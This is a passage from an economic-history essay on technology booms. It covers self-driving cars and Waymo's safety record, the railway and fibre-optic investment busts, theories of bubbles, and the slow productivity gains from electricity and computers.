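Google spent $1.1 billion on its self-driving car project between 2009 and 2015, then turned it into Waymo, a separate company under the same parent, Alphabet. The technology site The Information counted about $16 billion of spending by 30 companies through 2019. In October 2022, Max Chafkin put the industry's total at $100 billion in a Bloomberg Businessweek article headlined "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere."

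Argo AI closed the same month. Ford had promised the company $1 billion in 2017, and Volkswagen had later contributed $2.6 billion in cash and assets in a deal that valued Argo at over $7 billion. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off."

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lasted two years longer. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

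### Why the last part took longest

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the way while they worked the pedals. The public could not ride in a car with nobody at the wheel until 25 years later. Most driving consists of a few common situations that a machine can learn quickly, but the rest consists of a very large number of rare ones, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

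A simplified example shows what this does to a timetable. Suppose a car meets four groups of situations that it cannot handle:

| Kinds of situation | How often each kind occurs | How often the group occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Every 1,000 miles | Every 100 miles |
| 100 | Every 10,000 miles | Every 100 miles |
| 1,000 | Every 100,000 miles | Every 100 miles |
| 10,000 | Every million miles | Every 100 miles |

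Suppose a self-driving car has trouble with four groups of situations. Each group causes trouble once every 100 miles, so together they cause trouble every 25 miles. Suppose also that engineers can fix a kind of situation only after the car has met it a few times, and that each group is made up of rarer kinds than the one before. Engineers fix the first group after about 10,000 miles of driving, and trouble then comes every 33 miles. The second group takes about 100,000 miles and the third about a million, after which trouble still comes every 100 miles. The last group takes about 10 million. Anyone who extrapolated from the first months of such a project would expect to finish far too soon.

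Human drivers also set a high standard for safety. By the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers in its cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so a flawless 100-mile demonstration is almost no evidence of safety. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night would have needed about twelve years to drive that far.

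Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the company's view of what changed. Its early software used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and engineers could not maintain the system as it grew. Waymo replaced it with fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant. Unlike XCON's rules, a model of this kind may handle a situation that resembles others it has seen, even if no engineer prepared for it.

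Simulation also reduced the need to wait for rare events. In Waymo's simulator, other cars react when the Waymo car brakes or swerves, so engineers can stage a driver cutting across three lanes of a freeway as often as they like. Another program checks real and simulated driving for mistakes. In an unfamiliar scene, such as a police officer directing traffic at a crash, a model that processes images and language gives the car hints. This model is too slow to steer, so faster software controls the car.

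Waymo still supplements machine learning with detailed maps, laser sensors and a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, who warns that even the best AI models still "hallucinate" and that a car on the road cannot try again. He has a commercial reason to say so, because Waymo's competitor Tesla relies on cameras and a single system that goes from images to steering. No independent study has separated the effects of the larger models, the simulation and the sensors.

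Waymo also made the problem smaller by having its cars drive only within areas it has mapped and letting them stop and ask a person for help. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars stopped and asked for help 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, or about four times per 100 rides.

### The service in late 2026

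Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, counted Waymo in 15 US metropolitan areas in October, with a fleet of 4,000 to 4,500 cars, more than half of them in California. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles at the start of September, but only dozens each in Denver and San Antonio (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*).

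In February Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week nationwide, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Hubbard's analysis of state data shows that by September it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier. If its cars elsewhere were as busy, the national total would have been around 600,000. But Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months that spring and summer, and its California rides fell in July and August. Its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second.

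The safety record is the best evidence that the technology works. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes involving self-driving cars, whereas people often do not report real crashes. The researchers therefore excluded incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

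Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, almost the same as the independent result. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The company adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is reasonable but makes the result depend on a model. The comparison is also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are still too rare to compare with confidence. At the US average of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over Waymo's mileage.

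These results do not extend to other companies, whose crash rates the insurance institute could not calculate because they do not publish their driverless mileage. Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. More than a year later, in August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the fleet there appeared to be driving without supervision. By December Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*), about 0.1% of the number Musk had promised for 2020. Tesla did not disclose how many of its 10 million miles had a human supervisor. It serves eight cities in Texas and Florida, and its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have supervising drivers (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). Chinese companies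 are also expanding abroad, and Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) names WeRide and Pony.ai as serious competitors to Waymo.

It is much less clear whether any of this will be profitable. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several other young businesses. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the group had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Even if all of that revenue were Waymo's, the $126 billion valuation would be about 85 times its annualized revenue. The valuation comes from a $16 billion funding round in February. Alphabet itself reportedly supplied $13 billion of that, so the valuation is weak evidence of what outsiders would pay for the whole company.

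The industry still sets optimistic dates. Waymo aimed to reach a million rides a week and more than 20 cities in 2026, and to start a London service as early as September. In late October it operated in 15 metropolitan areas, and England was still on its list of planned expansions. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* relays a report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, about twice what it had in October. Krafcik had announced the same figure of 20,000 cars in 2018.

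### Late promises and failed ones

When a deadline passes, it is hard to tell whether a technology is late or will never work. By October 2022, Waymo was already carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver. Yet someone who read Chafkin's article that month had good reasons to give up on self-driving cars, after a decade of missed dates, $100 billion in spending and the closure of a leading company. The missed dates were stronger evidence that executives were bad at forecasting than that the cars would never work.

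How each technology responded to further effort was more informative. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs found that his chess machine gained roughly 200 rating points for each additional move it looked ahead, so faster computers could be expected to reach the champion's level eventually. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and about one year to drive the next 10 million. In the third quarter of 2026 it drove 33 million in California alone. With expert systems, by contrast, each added rule made the next one harder to add. This test is not foolproof, because progress can stall, but it could have distinguished these cases before the outcome was known.

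A technology may also succeed late through a different method, which does not help the people who funded the first attempt. Computers now converse and translate, as the Fifth Generation's planners hoped, but they learned from large amounts of text rather than hand-written logic. Japan's $400 million investment in the project contributed very little to this. Similarly, Waymo's success returned no money to Argo AI's backers.

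The delay has reduced the project's value even for Alphabet, which kept it going. If income expected from 2017, Brin's date, instead began in 2026, its present value would be about 58% lower at a discount rate of 10%. The product is also narrower than the one many people imagined in 2012. Passengers can hail a driverless car in certain cities, but nobody can yet buy one that drives itself anywhere and in all conditions.

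## Railways and fibre-optic networks: useful technology, ruined investors

Railways and fibre-optic cables worked as soon as companies installed them, which early AI and self-driving cars did not. Most of the people who bought shares near the top lost money anyway, because companies built far more than customers would pay for in the following years. Three booms of this kind are the usual precedents for today's spending on data centers:

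| | Britain's Railway Mania | American railroad boom | Telecom and dot-com boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What companies built** | About 5,000 miles of track, 1845–1852 | About 35,000 miles of track, 1865–1872 | Several national fibre networks, 1996–2001 |
| **Who paid** | Individual shareholders | Mostly bondholders, many of them European | Shareholders, bondholders, banks and equipment makers |
| **Peak yearly spending** | 7.3% of national output | Nearly 5% | Nearly 5%, for all information technology |
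| **Forecast** | Revenue grows tenfold in about six years | Settlers follow the tracks and supply the traffic | Internet traffic doubles every 100 days |
| **What ended it** | New lines earned too little | Lenders withdrew and a leading bank failed | Revenue could not cover the debts |
| **Investors' losses** | Share index fell 64% | A third of railroad bonds stopped paying interest | Nasdaq index fell 78% |
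| **Later value** | Basis of a 24,000-mile network | Carried US growth for half a century | Cheap capacity for later internet services |

### Britain's Railway Mania

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Companies needed Parliament's approval for each new line because they could not otherwise force landowners to sell. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives the mileage approved as 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. By 1848 Parliament had approved almost 12,000 miles in total, including the older lines, and about 60% of that was in service by 1852.

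Nearly all the money for the railways came from individuals, among them Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. Railway companies advertised their shares in newspapers. Buyers paid a deposit and owed the rest in installments, known as calls, as construction went on. This let people commit to more than they could comfortably afford, and they still owed the installments after share prices had fallen. Railway spending peaked at £44 million in 1847, half of all investment in the country and more than twice the government's military spending. According to Odlyzko, the railways' construction workers outnumbered the British Army by about two to one that year.

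The railways had revenue of about £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko infers from the size of the planned network and the profits investors hoped for that they were counting on about £60 million by the early 1850s, more than a tenth of national output. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million. He had to reconstruct the £60 million figure because hardly anyone at the time added up what all the lines together would have to earn. Even most critics missed this problem. *The Times* asked where the money for construction would come from, and many skeptics assumed that the lines would be profitable once they were finished.

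Promoters hired "traffic takers" to forecast demand for individual lines. They counted the passengers and goods already moving by road and canal along a proposed route, and assumed that a railway would double the number of passengers. This method had worked very well in the 1830s. By the mid-1840s, however, many proposed lines were competing for the same traffic, and the traffic takers probably counted much of it more than once.

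Odlyzko shows how an investor could have noticed the mistake. Tax records implied that passengers had traveled about 358 million miles by stagecoach in 1834. Doubling that figure and charging two old pence a mile gives about £6 million a year, and freight in the usual proportion brings the total to about £9 million. Yet the traffic takers' forecasts for lines approved by 1846, together with the older railways, came to at least £24 million. The actual figure for 1851 was £14.4 million. Odlyzko's estimate would have been more than a third too low because the economy grew and freight grew with it, but it was closer than the forecasts and would have correctly warned investors that they were too high.

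The new lines also cost more and earned less than expected. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports that promoters typically promised to build a mile of line for £20,000 and take in £2,000 a year from it. If running costs took 40% of revenue, as investors expected, the profit would have been £1,200, a return of 6%. Many investors hoped for revenue of £3,000, which would have meant 9%. The lines actually cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a year, about half of which went on running costs. The return was therefore roughly 1.3% to 2.5%, when safe government bonds paid about 3%.

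The East Anglian Railway did even worse than most. Its promoters planned 87 miles of track for £764,400 but built 68 miles for £1.25 million, and in 1855 it took in only half the revenue they had promised.

Railway share prices doubled between 1843 and 1845, according to *Railway Mania* (2011), a blog post by a financial historian. They then declined for four years, with the best-known index falling from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, which originally cost £50 each, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20. Investors who held bonds or preference shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders are paid, almost always did well.

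Many people blamed fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King," who had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks that accounting tricks hid the low profits for a while but did not cause them. Construction costs stayed high even after the collapse, when shareholders watched closely and professional accountants checked the books.

Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined extensive investor records and found that very few investors were naive. Railway insiders invested a great deal of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. Investors also had an encouraging precedent in Britain's smaller railway mania of the 1830s, which Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes as wildly speculative but profitable. Share prices had slumped then too, and people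 who held on had done well.

In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honor to the country but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures." In 1845 optimists had expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles of track by about 1851. The network eventually grew to about that size, peaking at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. By 1905 its revenue was £109 million, or 6% of national output. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that doing without railways in 1865 would have cost England and Wales roughly 6% to 11% of national income, depending mostly on how much passengers valued comfort. A better-planned network might have delivered more for the same money, but Odlyzko (2016) doubts that central planners in the 1840s would have designed one, because few people then understood how the economy would grow.

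### American railroads and the panic of 1873

The American railway network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872, according to the historian Ahamed's *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). Construction spending peaked at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of national output. Ahamed, who fears the AI boom will end similarly, puts current AI spending at 2% to 3% of output. More than three quarters of the railway money came from bonds, and much of it came from Europe.

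Bonds made the railroads prone to default. Suppose a railroad costs $10 million to build and raises $7.5 million of that by selling bonds that pay 7%. It then owes $525,000 a year in interest. If it earns only $450,000 a year after running costs, it defaults, even though it is earning 4.5% on its construction cost. A railroad that had sold only shares could have paid a smaller dividend and carried on.

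Railways laid much of the new track through thinly populated states, expecting settlers to follow and ship their crops by rail. The Northern Pacific took this idea furthest. It planned to build from Lake Superior to Puget Sound, on the Pacific coast, and to sell the land that the federal government had granted it along the route. Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, undertook to raise $100 million for the project. His advertising praised the northern climate so highly that skeptics called the route "Jay Cooke's banana belt."

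The Franco-Prussian War disrupted the European bond market in 1870, and investors were also growing wary of American railroads. By the fall of 1872 barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies paid dividends. By the start of 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million, and he began lending the Northern Pacific his bank's money, which depositors could withdraw at any time. On September 18 the large New York banks stopped lending to him, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years a third of all American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest.

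EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes a bubble in asset prices from one in construction, in which companies build much more than customers currently need. The two usually occur together, but the American case shows how much harm overbuilding can do even without a great rise in share prices. Bondholders had little to gain from a mania, since they could receive no more than their interest and principal, but they lent to railroads that did not have enough traffic.

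The panic set back railroad construction by about five years. Two more booms followed, and both ended in bust. Another group of investors finished the Northern Pacific in 1883, ten years after Cooke's failure, and the railroad went bankrupt again in 1893.

Economists disagree about how much railroads were worth to the United States. Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that without them, and with more canals and wagons instead, American output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower. In 2016, Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck used a more detailed model of transport routes and found a loss of about 3%, along with a 60% fall in the value of farmland. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later put the loss at roughly a quarter, because they also counted the growth of factories that cheaper transport made possible. All of these estimates imply a large gain for the country, although many of the network's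 builders went bankrupt.

### The telecom and dot-com boom

A 1996 law opened the American telephone industry to more competition, and companies such as Qwest, Level 3 and Global Crossing began to build fibre-optic networks, which carry data as pulses of light through glass strands. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks in the United States at about $100 billion, roughly 1% of annual national output. European phone companies paid governments about as much for third-generation mobile licenses. Ahamed's share for the whole boom is higher because he counts all investment in information technology, which rose from 3% of US output in 1995 to nearly 5% in 2000.

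The new carriers sold shares and bonds and borrowed from banks and from the companies that made their equipment. The equipment makers' loans were a form of circular financing, in which a supplier lends to or invests in a customer who spends the money on the supplier's products. This raises the supplier's sales at once, but the supplier loses both the sales and the loans if its customers fail. Lucent, a leading equipment maker, had committed about $8 billion to such loans by 2000. One borrower, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million.

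Carriers justified the construction by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new to most people. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998. That same year, Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, estimated that traffic was doubling only about once a year. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, were still making the 100-day claim in 2000.

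Traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated US internet traffic at about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996. Growing 25,000-fold would have brought it to about 130 gigabytes a month per person by the end of 2000. Most households still had dial-up modems, which could download about 18 gigabytes a month if they ran day and night, so each person would have needed about seven of them.

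Meanwhile, engineers were greatly increasing the capacity of each fibre. In the early 1990s a long-distance fibre typically used one laser beam carrying 2.5 billion bits a second. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many beams of slightly different colors through the same fibre and separates them at the far end. By about 2000 manufacturers offered systems with 160 beams of 10 billion bits a second each, 640 times the earlier capacity. A carrier could install such a system by replacing the electronics at the ends of a cable and the amplifiers along it, without digging a new trench. Not every old fibre could take the fastest equipment, but most of the 16-fold growth in traffic between 1996 and 2000 could have traveled through cables that were already in the ground.

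The carriers therefore had far too much capacity. Merrill Lynch estimated in 2001 that they were using less than 3% of what the US long-distance networks could carry. Once a cable is in place, sending more data through it costs very little, so rivals with idle fibre cut prices well below what they needed to repay their debts. Odlyzko considers the overbuilding a worse mistake than the Railway Mania because a much simpler calculation would have exposed it.

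Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. The stock market had once valued it at more than $40 billion, but a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, after admitting to accounting fraud. The same month, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told the Senate that telecom companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value.

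Many of the internet companies that were supposed to fill the networks with traffic failed too. The Nasdaq index, which includes most large American technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Even Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%, though the company later became one of the most valuable in the world.

The fibre stayed in the ground, and new owners who had bought it cheaply could profit while charging low prices. Video streaming and cloud computing later depended on cheap long-distance capacity. How much of this benefit came from the overbuilding is unclear, because wavelength-division multiplexing would have made capacity much cheaper anyway.

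### Two theories of technology bubbles

The economist Carlota Perez argues that bubbles are a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. In her account, which the magazine strategy+business summarizes, a technological revolution begins with an installation period of 20 to 30 years, when speculative money pays for new infrastructure and many competing companies, most of which fail. After a crash and recession, the technology spreads through the economy during a deployment period of another 20 to 30 years, when producers rather than financiers decide where to invest. A bubble can be useful to society because more cautious investors would not pay for a national network before it had customers.

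The finance professors Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, explain the same rise and fall without any speculation. In their model, nobody knows at first whether a new technology will make the economy more or less productive. Firms try it on a small scale, and everyone learns from the results. The whole economy then adopts it only if

estimated gain ≥ −log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

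Here κ is the share of capital lost in converting to the new technology, γ measures how much people dislike risk, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A increases with the time left to benefit from the technology. The first term covers the capital lost in converting, and the second compensates for the chance that converting turns out to be a mistake.

While few firms use the technology, its failure would hurt only those firms. Investors can protect themselves by owning other shares, so they don't demand a high return for this risk. Once the whole economy is likely to adopt the technology, a disappointment would hurt nearly every investment at once. Investors then demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay for shares.

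For example, suppose a share is expected to pay 6 a year indefinitely and investors require a return of 6%. Its price is 6 / 0.06, or 100. The technology then does well in trials, the expected payment doubles to 12, and the required return rises slightly to 7%. The price rises to 171. When adoption is nearly certain, the expected payment is 13, but investors now require 13%, so the price falls by 42%, back to 100, even though the expected payment has risen.

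Investors in the model cannot predict this fall because they do not know whether people will adopt the technology. They earn a fair return for the risk across all new technologies, including those that nobody adopts. The pattern looks like a bubble partly because historians study the technologies that succeeded.

Pástor and Veronesi tested their model on the internet boom using beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the rest of the market. In their model, beta should rise as adoption approaches, because the technology's risk spreads to the whole economy. The Nasdaq's beta doubled between 1997 and 2002, and its volatility tripled. They found a similar rise in beta for American railroad shares in the 1850s, before a low point in 1857, but did not study the panic of 1873.

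Fama's argument about price data implies that we cannot distinguish the two theories from a price chart alone. Pástor and Veronesi's theory predicts that beta will rise before prices reach bottom, and that the shares of older industries will bottom out at about the same time as those prices. Perez's theory predicts that prices will rise above anything that later profits could justify, usually when interest rates are low and many buyers plan to resell quickly.

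Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, made this comparison for a boom in British bicycle shares. His price index for the shares more than tripled in early 1896 and had fallen 76% from its peak by the end of 1898. Volatility rose and fell roughly as Pástor and Veronesi would expect, but beta hardly changed, and prices reached their low in 1900, about four years after bicycles had become common. Dividends also grew far too slowly to justify the peak prices. Interest rates were unusually low in 1896, and newspapers described widespread buying for quick resale. Quinn concludes that Perez's theory fits better.

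The bicycle is not an ideal test, however, because it was never likely to change productivity across the economy. Its risk might have stayed confined to bicycle companies even if Pástor and Veronesi are right about larger technologies. Railways were large enough, but Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, found little evidence that this mechanism explains the Railway Mania. The new lines' low earnings also suggest that it doesn't, because the example above does not require profits to disappoint.

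Speculation may not have caused the Railway Mania. According to *Railway Mania*, Gareth Campbell argues that investors priced railway shares rationally given the dividends that companies had paid and would soon pay. If so, their main error was an honest but badly mistaken forecast of the more distant future. Odlyzko replies, in effect, that investors could have made a better forecast with widely available information and ordinary arithmetic. The two views are compatible if investors looked carefully at the next few dividends and hardly at all at the industry's total revenue.

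Wang and Chen draw on both theories in their study of AI. A sharp fall in AI shares could help distinguish the theories. It would support Pástor and Veronesi if profits kept meeting expectations while AI shares moved more and more closely with the whole market. It would fit Perez better if it came after profits had disappointed, although an honest mistake about demand could also cause such a fall.

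One objection to Perez's theory is that she fits the pattern to events after they have happened. Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, notes that her 2002 book placed the internet in the middle of a transition to a golden age, just after the dot-com crash. But *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) treated that crash and the 2008 financial crisis as two stages of one event, equivalent to the crash of 1929. *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez, 2012) still placed the world at the turning point. If a turning point can last ten years or more, almost any crash will fit the pattern.

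The American railroads fit Perez's dates poorly. She places the turning point of the railway age around 1850, so the panic of 1873 came more than 20 years into what should have been the calmer period. Scholars also disagree about which technologies count as revolutions, and *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) surveys that dispute. A regular cycle is easier to find if you can choose both the revolutions and their dates.

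Perez deserves credit for correctly predicting in 2002, when many investors had given up on the internet, that it would spread much further. Her broader claim that a useful technology can survive a crash also holds for all three booms here, although these booms are well known partly because their technologies survived.

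## Electricity and computers: why productivity gains came decades late

Electric motors and computers had plenty of customers, unlike railways and fibre-optic cables, which disappointed investors because too few customers used them at first. But for decades, motors and computers hardly seemed to increase the economy's total output. People who expect a great deal from AI often cite electricity and computers, as Wang and Chen do, to explain why AI's benefits might take time to appear in national statistics.

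Economists use two measures of productivity. Labor productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is output relative to labor and capital combined, so it rises only when an economy gets more out of the same workers and equipment.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. It lit about 400 lamps on its first day and more than 10,000 by the following year. But according to David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, electric light had reached only 3% of American homes by 1899, and it took roughly two more decades to reach half of them. Factories were about as slow. The figures below come from Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, a history of how American factories electrified:

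| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Electric share of power for driving machinery** | Under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| **Output per hour worked (1879 = 100)** | 146 | 167 | 187 | 322 |
| **Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100)** | 70 | 59 | 49 | 75 |

David, an economic historian at Stanford, argued that the delay came from factory layout. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop the whole plant. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and builders stacked floors to keep the shafts short.

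The first manufacturers to buy large motors put them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside had not changed.

In the 1890s some factories switched to group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors, and a department with no work could switch off its own. Devine reports that group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even the largest of these savings cut total costs by less than 1%.

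The big gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through the plant. Without overhead shafts, they could install cranes and skylights and construct lighter, single-story buildings. They could also move or repair one machine while the others kept running. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers who had electrified their machinery. Output had often risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and number of workers.

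### Why the gain waited until the 1920s

Owners had little reason to tear down factories that still worked. According to David, the best electric plants appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and metal products, which needed new buildings anyway. Elsewhere, many owners added motors for group drive and kept the old engines and shafts as idle capacity. This added capital without adding much output, which held down measured productivity.

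Machine-tool makers also had to adapt their products for unit drive. In 1901 most machine tools still came with pulleys for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products. Unit drive was also expensive. It often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Many small firms could not afford their own power plant and had to wait for the electric utilities, whose prices did not fall substantially until 1914 to 1917.

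The gain was very large when it came. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. In the data Devine used, factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

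Electricity was probably not the only cause of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. David compared industries statistically and linked about half of the acceleration to the growth in electric motors. The First World War and then new laws had also ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Expensive labor gave manufacturers another reason to reorganize. In Britain, which built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. The British case makes it less likely that American productivity accelerated during electrification by coincidence, but Britain's slower growth suggests that electrification alone would not have produced the American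 rate of 5% a year.

Newer research suggests that individual factories may not have had to wait so long. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared American industries and counties between 1890 and 1940, using differences in their distance from early hydroelectric plants. It found that electricity raised labor productivity quickly and that the gains lasted. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) found that individual manufacturers in North Carolina that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

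The first factories to adopt a technology can gain quickly even if national productivity rises much later. If electrification makes a factory 25% more productive, and the factories that have electrified produce 5% of all manufacturing output, manufacturing productivity rises by only about 1.3%. Over a decade or two, that increase would be too gradual to notice in the national figures. The slow spread of electrification would then explain most of the delay, and anyone who looked at the right factories would have seen the benefits early.

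### The Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow reviewed a book about the decline of American manufacturing in *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987). The book argued that programmable automation was revolutionizing industry, but denied that it needed to show a break in productivity growth. Solow called this a "cop-out" and wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

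*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that American labor productivity grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 but had grown by only 1.1% a year since then. Yet computers rose from almost none of companies' real spending on equipment in 1975 to more than 27% in 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

One explanation is that there were fewer computers than it seemed. Companies replaced them so often that they still made up only about 2% of the capital stock or less. An input's contribution to output growth is roughly its share of costs multiplied by its own growth rate. If computers account for 1% of costs and their number grows by 20% a year, they add 0.2 percentage points, which is about what the studies Triplett reviewed found. Another explanation is that banks and insurers, whose output is hard to measure,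 used computers heavily. Companies also wasted a lot of money. Triplett cites a 1998 newspaper report that they abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects before completion.

David himself argued that it was too early to judge. In 1990 the microprocessor was about 20 years old, as Edison's electric lamp had been in 1900.

A few years later, American labor productivity growth picked up, averaging about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and staying high even after the dot-com crash. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to the production and use of information technology. But growth then fell to about 1.3% a year between 2005 and 2016. *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides by Syverson (2022), shows a slowdown in 27 of 32 OECD countries. The computer revival lasted about nine years, whereas the high growth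 that began with electrified factories continued, with interruptions, into the 1970s.

Triplett doubted that electricity was a good guide to computers. The price of computing power had fallen more than 2,000-fold in about 45 years, while electricity did not start to get cheaper until its fourth decade. Because computers became cheap so fast, they replaced mechanical calculators almost at once. Companies computerized their most valuable tasks first, so each later use tended to be worth less. If that is right, there were no large delayed gains to wait for.

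The revival counts against Triplett's pessimism but only partly supports the analogy with electricity. Part of the acceleration came from rapid progress in making chips and computers, which has no close parallel in the redesign of factories. David and Wright themselves thought the history of electricity showed only that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, not that a surge had to come.

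### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) turned the argument about delay into a general model. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to train its workers, change its procedures and adapt its software. This work creates something of lasting value, but national accounts record much of it only as a cost. During this work, the firm's measured productivity is too low because part of its output goes uncounted. Later, its measured productivity growth is too high because the firm is using an asset that isn't counted as an input. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J.

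The two versions of productivity are:

measured productivity = goods produced / recorded inputs

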